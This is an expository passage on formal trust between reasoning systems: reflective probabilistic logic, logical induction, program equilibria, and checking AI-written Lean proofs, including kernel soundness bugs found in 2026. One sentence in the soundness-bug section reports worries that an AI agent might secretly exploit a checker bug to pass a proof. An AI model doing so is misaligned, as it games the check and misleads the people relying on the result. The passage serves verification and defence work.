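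Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz built on this in a 2013 paper. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They consider functions P that assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences that contain a symbol for P itself. P must be coherent, meaning that a total weight of 1 can be spread over the possible interpretations of the language so that P(φ) is the weight of the interpretations in which φ is true. P must also assign probability 1 to every theorem of a base theory such as ZFC.

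Ideally, P would describe its own values exactly. For all rational numbers a and b, we would have:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

No coherent P can satisfy this rule in both directions. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P(G) < 1, the rule gives "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" probability 1. G is equivalent to that statement, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" also has probability 1, and the rule read from right to left gives P(G) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

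Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows how this avoids the paradox. Let G now be equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.8". If P(G) were above 0.8, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.8, the same reasoning would make it 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 0.8.

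P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and does the same for any narrower interval around 0.8. But it also assigns probability 0.8 to the false statement that P(⌜G⌝) is below 0.8. P therefore describes its own values with an error smaller than any positive number, and this error is enough to prevent the contradiction.

To show that such a P exists, the paper pairs each candidate function with the set of coherent functions that describe it correctly. A fixed-point theorem from topology then guarantees that some function belongs to its own set.

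*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, notes that this proof does not show how to compute P. No program can compute P, even roughly. P gives 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, so a program that approximated P could separate the two kinds by checking whether each value was nearer to 1 or to 0. No program can do this for all sentences of a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) mentions algorithms that approach a coherent distribution in the limit, but there is no general way to tell how close their current values are to that limit.

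The loophole also has a limit that resembles Gödel's. P satisfies the reflection principle, but assigning probability 1 to the general statement that it does would lead to a contradiction. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent P satisfying the principle can give any positive probability to the claim that P is coherent and obeys a version of the principle stated inside the language. The result rules out the approach that prompted the post, which was to start with a small probability for this claim and raise it by repeated conditioning. In the comments, one reader derives a weaker version of the principle with a small margin of error for each individual sentence, but thinks Christiano has a proof that P cannot be certain of the version covering all sentences at once if the margin is small.

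Two peers that shared P could describe each other's beliefs almost perfectly, but they would have nothing to learn from each other, because P already gives probability 1 to every theorem. The AI that found a lemma on another machine's display, by contrast, had not finished reasoning and was trying to benefit from a machine that had got further.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for unfinished reasoning. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from 1+1=2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if φ is true, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2, even without having calculated the digit.

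*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces coherence with a condition that a computer can meet. Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. As the days pass, a slow process prints theorems of some theory. Traders look for mispriced sentences. A trader can be any strategy that a program can write out on each day n in time polynomial in n.

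A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. To check this, we value the trader's shares in every way that fits the theorems printed so far. If the market always priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents, for example, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem appeared, each new share would bring a sure profit of 50 cents, so its gains would grow without limit while its greatest possible loss stayed fixed.

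Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares that must be worth at least $10 in total. Traders could exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one for any theory whose axioms a program can list. Each day, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without that rule, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would have no workable price, because traders would rush to buy at 49 cents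 and to sell at 50. With smooth orders, they do neither at some price in between. In a sequence where the nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, those prices approach 80 cents as n grows.

#### Confidence in a peer's consistency

A logical inductor that uses PA as its theory comes to trust PA in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than PA.

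Two inductors can each become nearly certain that the other's theory has no proof of a contradiction up to enormous lengths. This holds even when one uses PA and the other PA+1, although the only known way for PA to prove such statements about PA+1 is to check every string. This circular trust is harmless because neither inductor has proved the statement about the other.

Assuming that every theory is consistent until a contradiction turns up would give the same confidence, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. But a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists a series of them, the inductor's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have appeared by day n.

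The price of the unlimited statement "PA is consistent" settles strictly between $0 and $1, because PA can neither prove nor refute the statement.

#### Trust in one's own later prices

The self-trust theorem states, roughly, that an inductor gives φ a probability of at least p, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p. For example, an inductor that now gives φ a low probability will still give it at least 95%, conditional on later giving it more than 95%.

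The exact statement uses a weight w. It is 0 if the later price of φ is at or below p, rises smoothly just above p, and is 1 if the price is clearly higher. The theorem says that the inductor's present estimate of "w if φ is true, otherwise 0" is at least p times its estimate of w, with an error that vanishes as the days go on. It follows in two steps:

1. The present estimate of "w if φ is true, otherwise 0" is nearly equal to the present estimate of w times the *later price* of φ. An inductor cannot keep expecting its prices to move in a predictable direction, even in cases picked out by w, because traders would profit from the pattern.
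2. Whenever w is above 0, the later price is above p. So w times the later price is at least p times w.

The weight must be smooth. Suppose φ says that its own later price will be below 50 cents. If that price turns out to be 50 cents or more, φ is false, so in exactly those cases an inductor should not trust its later self about φ. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require that trust.

This guarantee is the closest thing so far to the reflection that Löb's theorem rules out for proof-based reasoners, but it is much weaker. It applies to long sequences of sentences rather than to any single one, and only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so a builder could not use it to approve a particular successor at a particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently. The algorithm also doesn't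 make decisions.

#### Can one inductor trust another?

The theorem does cover an exact copy. If B runs the same algorithm as A on the same stream of theorems, their prices are identical each day. A can therefore defer, in the approximate sense above, to a copy that has run for longer. Two identical theorem provers could not do this without access to each other's proofs.

The argument fails at step 2 if B isn't a copy of A. The weight w now depends on B's later price, but step 1 still introduces A's later price. The argument would need A's price to be above p whenever B's is, which is the agreement between A and B that the theorem was supposed to establish. B's record, rather than the self-trust theorem, may give A good grounds for deferring to B.

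The MATS page *Abram Demski* describes a research project for AI safety trainees and includes the general question "When should one inductor trust another?" In Demski's model, one inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other represents the progress of AI.

### Trust as not wanting to change the other agent

Demski and colleagues define trust by preferences instead of beliefs. One agent trusts another, with respect to a particular range of modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of them to the other agent given the opportunity. Their theorems, which they describe as sketches, concern an agent that could modify its own later decisions. The 2013 work on self-modifying agents addressed the same question for reasoners that need proofs.

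These agents use updateless decision theory, which selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. For this version, Demski and colleagues need to assume only fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends on the behaviour it leads to and not on whether self-modification produced that behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modifications then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without them, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

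They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so there is no later decision to trust. In the other version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose a reasoning system has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it does better by pressing red. It would then have a reason to modify itself.

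The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Given this coordination assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues object that the result depends too heavily on the coordination assumption, and that the agent's trust rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

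Their third theorem comes closer to what they want. The agent knows only that its later actions will come from the same decision rule, not which actions they will be. But each self-modification may change only one response, and the theorem needs another strong assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax". Under this assumption, the agent's estimate of how good a later choice will be is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities. Christiano's framework could supply these, but no program can run it.

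*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace that assumption with a condition that the agent can verify for itself, if it accepts bounded optimality. If it requires the best possible result, it has to explore its environment instead.

All three theorems are about a single agent with one set of goals. Two peers with different goals might want to modify each other even if both reasoned perfectly. The fairness assumption also fails in some of the games described earlier. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an agent that meets it has a reason to rewrite its own code even if it already behaves cooperatively. Programs that respond only to what their opponents do give no such reason.

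### Running the other program

The simplest simulating program would run its opponent and copy the result, but two of them would go on simulating each other forever.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, is to let the program occasionally skip the simulation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, defines the ε-grounded FairBot as follows:

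- With probability ε, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and do whatever it does.

When two copies meet, each simulation in the chain has a chance ε of being the last. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that action, and so on back up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate, however long the chain is.

With ε = 0.05, the first program starts a simulation with probability 0.95, that simulation starts another with probability 0.95, and so on. The expected number of simulations is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 0.95/0.05 = 19, so each player averages 20 runs, counting the original program. Half of all chains end within 14 runs, and about one in 170 takes more than 100.

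Because of ε, the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, when ε is 0.05, DefectBot averages 1.1 points against the grounded FairBot, which averages 0.95. DefectBot's owner would still do much better with a program that cooperates, since mutual cooperation gives 2 points. A smaller ε reduces the grounded FairBot's loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, to an average of 99 when ε is 0.01. Oesterheld's equilibrium holds for ε up to 2/3 with slightly different payoffs. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the limit is 1/2.

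Unlike FairBot, this program isn't strictly unexploitable, but it uses no axioms, so it doesn't need a sound theory and a false axiom like FairBot-U's cannot cause it to err. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, adds that the program can deal with opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. It still needs the opponent's complete program, and that program has to finish running.

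### Three or more players

With three players, the small chance of stopping is no longer enough to make the simulations reliably end. Each program has a 5% chance of stopping and otherwise simulates both of the others, so it starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. The tenth level has about 600 simulations on average, and there is only about a 5% chance that the process ever finishes.

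Simulating one opponent at random stops the growth but may not provide enough information. Suppose player 1 must punish whichever of the other two players defects first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so each simulated program finds a smaller count and the depth of simulation cannot exceed the original count. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and if the programs store their results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially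 with 1/ε.

The simulated levels work like the rounds of a repeated game, in which players can respond to everything that has happened so far. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove that these programs can achieve any average payoffs the players could get by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could limit them to. For each such set of payoffs, some equilibrium of the programs gives exactly those payoffs if ε is small enough.

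Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect and the rest cooperate, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do, everyone gets 9.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same in every simulation it runs or appears in. In a quarter of cases, the others see pirate 1 cooperate in a simulation, so they cooperate too. Each of the others runs its own simulations with its own random numbers, so the results are independent of what pirate 1 really does. They therefore sometimes cooperate when it defects and punish it when it cooperates. Whatever punishment they choose, pirate 1 averages at least 10.65 pieces, more than the 10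 it would get from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs, although it is one when they share random numbers.

This problem does not arise if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, for example, a player starts with 1 point, gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that independent random numbers are enough to reach any payoffs the players could get by acting independently, again provided that each gets strictly more than the others could limit them to. In general, independent random numbers are not enough, and no simulation-based program of the kind the paper considers can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs do. Which equilibria remain possible is an open question.

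### Do simulating and proof-based programs cooperate?

Two teams may choose different methods, so it matters whether a program that simulates can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Oesterheld proves that it can, again using Löb's theorem. Let c be the sentence "the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves c, FairBot cooperates, because that is FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
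3. PA can verify both steps, so it proves □c → c.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves c. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so the grounded FairBot cooperates too.

CIMCIC needs only step 2, because that step is the conditional it looks for: if it cooperates, so does its opponent.

PrudentBot is harder to handle because it also checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε, so a PrudentBot that requires certain defection rejects it. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot instead accepts any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least a threshold θ. This PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

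The table assumes that ε is 0.05 and that the theories PA and PA+1 are sound.

| Opponent | Opponent's action | Grounded FairBot's action |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Cooperates 5% of the time |
| CliqueBot | Defects | Cooperates 5% of the time |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot, θ = 0.95 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
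| PrudentBot, θ = 1 | Defects | Cooperates 5% of the time |

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but they affect how much computation the simulation takes. To simulate DupocBot, the grounded FairBot has to carry out DupocBot's entire proof search, which is practical only if DupocBot tries promising proofs first. Teams that mix the two methods therefore need to agree not only to cooperate, but also that the proof-based program will tolerate the simulating program's ε and search fast enough to be simulated.

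## Exchanging proofs and checking the proof checkers

When B offers a theorem φ, it can send the complete proof, and A can check each line against A's own axioms and rules without predicting or simulating B. If every line passes, A has proved φ itself. A doesn't need the sentence "if B proves φ, then φ", which by Löb's theorem it generally cannot prove, so it doesn't matter whether B is sound or even consistent. A could accept a proof from a machine whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent", as long as the proof doesn't use that axiom. B can check A's proofs in the same way, so the method suits two equal systems.

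B can also send A a program with a proof that the program never divides by zero. A can check the proof and run the program without knowing how B wrote it. The proof covers only that program, so B's next one needs its own proof.

A has to check B's proofs in its own theory. Suppose A reasons in PA, and B sends a proof of φ written for the proof assistant Lean, whose logic is much stronger. A can run Lean's checker and confirm that it accepts the proof, but this shows only that Lean proves φ. To conclude φ, A would also need the reflection principle "if Lean proves φ, then φ", which PA can prove only if it already proves φ.

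A receiver with a stronger theory is better placed. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean with ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The two systems prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of them, so a Lean proof of such a formula has a counterpart in the set theory, though somebody still has to produce it. The older result that the two systems are equiconsistent would not guarantee a counterpart, because ZFC and ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) are also equiconsistent but prove different theorems.

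### AI-written proofs in autumn 2026

Mathematicians now receive many proofs from AI systems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and around 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

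Reading 13 million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days, so the receiver has to leave most of the checking to a program. In Lean this program is the kernel, a small component that checks every proof. Each statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. The much larger software that helps people and AI systems write proofs can contain mistakes without endangering the result, because the kernel should reject any faulty expression that software produces.

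### Agreeing on the statement

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers expect. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, because a working kernel accepts no proof of a false statement.

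Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction of this kind, which lets 3 + 3 pass as the required sum for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof of this misstated version passed all six kernel checks, but in an audit of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one.

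Even a theorem stated in good faith can be hard to read. Axiom's classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the sporadic simple groups, which belong to no infinite family. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence that the altered Goldbach conjecture is stated correctly, because the mistake in the statement is what makes it provable.

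Some of the code in OpenAI's release is about a different theorem from the one the paper announces. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. That leaves about 252 main results with a formal statement, or 35% of the 722 papers. The 290 theorems would be about 40% of the papers, so this count and the 45% figure may count different things. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Xena says that nobody has yet done all the necessary checks for many of the papers, but sees no reason to expect failures.

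The receiver can prevent a substitution by writing the statement itself. Lean's tool comparator works this way, and its page on the package index Reservoir shows the set-up:

1. The receiver writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, with no proof, and lists the axioms it will allow.
2. The sender supplies a "solution" file that contains the proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage hostile code can do, and exports the proof.
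4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks the proof with one or more kernels and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge.

The sender then cannot change the theorem unnoticed, but a mistake in the challenge file remains the receiver's problem.

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They warn that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among the theorems that mathematicians have formalized. Both can be right, because a correct formal proof establishes its own statement even if the written proof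 has a gap. The difference matters to a receiver only if it reuses the written argument and not just the theorem.

### Running the check

Building a Lean project runs code that its author wrote, and that code could delete the receiver's files. The Xena post describes how its writer therefore put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before compiling it. The computer ran out of memory, and the writer would not make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A hostile sender could tamper with a machine it lends, so a cautious receiver would want its own.

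The size of recent proofs is also becoming a problem for checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the present method of rechecking proofs with external kernels does not scale that far. Exchanging proofs avoids the logical obstacle, but the receiver still needs enough computing resources to check them.

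The receiver also needs to know which program produced the verdict. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows these marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem. The fault was in a text-slicing function that misbehaved when given an enormous position, and Ilunga stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, says the check marks are enough for everyday work with trusted libraries, but it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends comparator for those.

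### Inspecting the axioms

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". A check mark can still appear beside a theorem that depends on an unfinished one. Lean treats each gap as an axiom, so the receiver can find gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary finished proof uses at most three standard axioms. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation, because an author could have added the theorem itself as an axiom.

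Some proofs also rely on the result of running compiled code, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Using compiled code saves time, but it means the receiver also has to trust the compiler. The external checkers cannot check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

A proof can make strong assumptions even when its list of axioms is short. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, points out that Lean would report no axioms for a fully constructive proof that PA is consistent. Much of Lean's strength is in its rules for forming types, which the list leaves out. A receiver that uses PA therefore cannot conclude from an empty list that PA proves the theorem, since PA cannot prove its own consistency.

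### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug in a checker lets it accept a proof of a false statement. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, a talk about verifying that proof assistant, Harrison (2006) described a "robust view" that such bugs do happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That view assumes that authors run into bugs by accident, an assumption that is less safe now that AI systems can search for them.

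On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the false proof to the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches are stored as a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these types into simpler ones, and the translation dropped certain unused parameters before the kernel had checked them. An invalid expression in one of those parameters could lead to a proof of "False", Lean's version of 0=1. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the Lean team posted a fix an hour after the report.

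The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, though only in a version that was a week out of date. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, but the old version failed to check a name elsewhere. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

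Carneiro found another bug while trying to prove the kernel correct in *Lean4Lean*. For each expression, Lean stores a number that shows whether the expression contains certain variables. If the expression was nested too deeply, the calculation overflowed, and Lean printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". The kernel could then treat an expression as constant when it depended on a variable, which made it possible to derive that two different universes of types were equal. Carneiro noticed the fault when the proof of a lemma about the code failed, and worked backwards from there to an exploit.

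Lean's record is not unusually bad. Lean 3, the previous version, had no reported kernel soundness bugs in its entire release history, and Carneiro attributes the later bugs to features the developers added for speed. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) report that people have found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

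Breitner says that the number of bugs found in proof checkers rose briefly in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might secretly exploit a bug instead. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. Still, a receiver who relies on a kernel has good reason to want one that has itself been proved correct.

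### Who checks the checker?

Gödel's second theorem restricts proofs about a checker's logic, but not proofs that its code follows that logic. The verified checkers therefore either add an assumption or prove something weaker than consistency.

| Checker | What its proof establishes | Assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (model of the core) | The logic is sound and consistent | The verified logic has no axiom of infinity, or the verifying logic has an extra axiom |
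| Candle | Every exported theorem is valid, down to the machine code | Validity refers to universes of sets whose existence the proof does not establish |
| Verified Coq checker | The type checker follows Coq's rules | Simplifying expressions always comes to an end, and the logic has some other expected properties |
| Lean4Lean | The main functions of the type checker are correct | Inductive types and the addition of new definitions remain unfinished |
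| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory is consistent |

#### HOL Light and Candle

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code, and Harrison verified a detailed model of its core, leaving out the rules for making definitions. HOL Light's logic builds types from truth values and a basic type of individuals by repeatedly forming function types. To show that the rules preserve truth, Harrison needed one collection large enough to contain a copy of every such type. This collection must be larger than the type of individuals, and whenever it is larger than some set, it must also be larger than the collection of that set's subsets. HOL can prove that such a collection exists if the logic being verified has no axiom of infinity. For the logic with that axiom, Harrison had to assume this as an extra axiom, but his two proofs are otherwise the same.

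In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended the proof to definitions and connected it to an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Because Gödel's theorem would prevent them from constructing a universe of sets inside HOL, they listed the properties that such a universe must have and used those to define what the logic means.

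In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) describe a complete proof assistant, built on CakeML, that works much like HOL Light. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* states the theorem that every fact exported by the running machine code is valid in higher-order logic (HOL). Because the theorem covers the machine code and not just the source code, a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. The theorem alone does not show that HOL is consistent, however. A sentence is valid if it holds in every suitable universe, so if there were no suitable universe, every sentence would be valid, even a contradiction.

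Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted HOL to go further and use results about an inner copy of itself as its own facts. To get this principle, they assume a large enough type, and they try to match that assumption to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. As on a ladder of theories, the added reasoning power requires a stronger assumption.

#### Coq and Lean

The correctness proof for the verified Coq checker assumes strong normalization, the principle that any sequence of steps simplifying a valid expression must end, along with several other properties of Coq's logic. The guarantee that the checker finishes also depends on this principle, because the checker decides whether two expressions are equal by simplifying them. Strong normalization would imply that Coq is consistent, so a consistent Coq cannot prove it in full, and the checker comes with no proof of Coq's consistency.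 Given these assumptions, the correctness proof can still rule out the programming mistakes that caused so many of Coq's bugs.

Carneiro had earlier proved the logic of Lean 3 consistent, assuming that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for each number n. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In the published work, Carneiro has verified the type checker for a fixed collection of definitions. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, and Lean4Lean's code for them was copied from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too. Verifying that code would have exposed the bug.

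The urgency in 2026 led Breitner to try a separate route, supervising AI models as they wrote con-leche. De Moura describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. The proof interprets each Lean expression as a set, following Carneiro's model, and shows that everything con-leche accepts holds under this interpretation. False has no proof in the model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False if the set theory is consistent. Lean cannot prove outright that the set theory is consistent without proving its own logic consistent.

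Even with the extra safety, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But its proof covers only the code, not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate the kernel into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that this version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to let a false proof through both kernels.

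### When two checkers accept the same proof

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one faulty proof in a million would get past both. If both accept a proof, that is therefore strong evidence that a bug did not let it through, provided that their mistakes are unrelated and nobody is looking for proofs that exploit bugs in both checkers.

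The Collatz case shows how each condition can fail. Lean4Lean and the official kernel shared a bug because one had copied the other's design. Nanoda was independent, but a single proof exploited different bugs in nanoda and the official kernel. De Moura still considers independent checking effective, because the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI later used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean now ships with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection.

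More checkers would not help if the logic itself were at fault. If Lean's rules allowed a proof of False, every kernel that followed them correctly would accept it, and all 36 could agree. On the earlier diagram, faithful checkers of the same logic share one point, so their agreement adds no arrow. They also cannot remove the assumption in a verified checker's soundness theorem by accepting its proof. The official kernel has accepted the theorem that con-leche never accepts False if the set theory is consistent, and the theorem would still depend on that consistency however many other kernels accepted it.

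## Judging a system whose code cannot be fully read

A proof that passes the checks is valid no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to trust a language model that supplies one. But language models also produce advice and assurances about other models, and these rarely come with a proof. A language model is a neural network, a program that computes its output from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It has no list of axioms, and even people who have all the weights cannot work out from them how the model will behave in general. Many of the people and systems that work with it do not have the weights and can only send it questions.

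### What remains of the impossibility result

Gödel's theorem applies to theories, but the statements a language model endorses do not form one. The model may endorse φ and φ → ψ but reject ψ, or endorse φ in one conversation and ¬φ in the next. D2 therefore fails if □φ means "the model endorses φ", and the general form of Löb's theorem that Saitou and Noguchi formalized assumes D2 and D3. So Löb's theorem does not stop two language models from endorsing each other as reliable, but they can do this just as easily when both are unreliable.

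The theorem still limits the formal proofs that models write. If PA is consistent, no network, however capable, can find a PA proof of Con(PA), because none exists. Two networks that accept only what they can prove in PA face the same limit as two ordinary theorem provers.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a related limit that applies to the networks themselves. They consider any AI system A that runs as a program and judges whether other programs halt on every input. A may answer "don't know". It is *accurate* if all the verdicts it does give are correct, and *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. For any such A, they construct a program G, which takes as input a program P and a record T:

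1. G checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always halts. If not, G stops.
2. If so, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns something different from P's answer.

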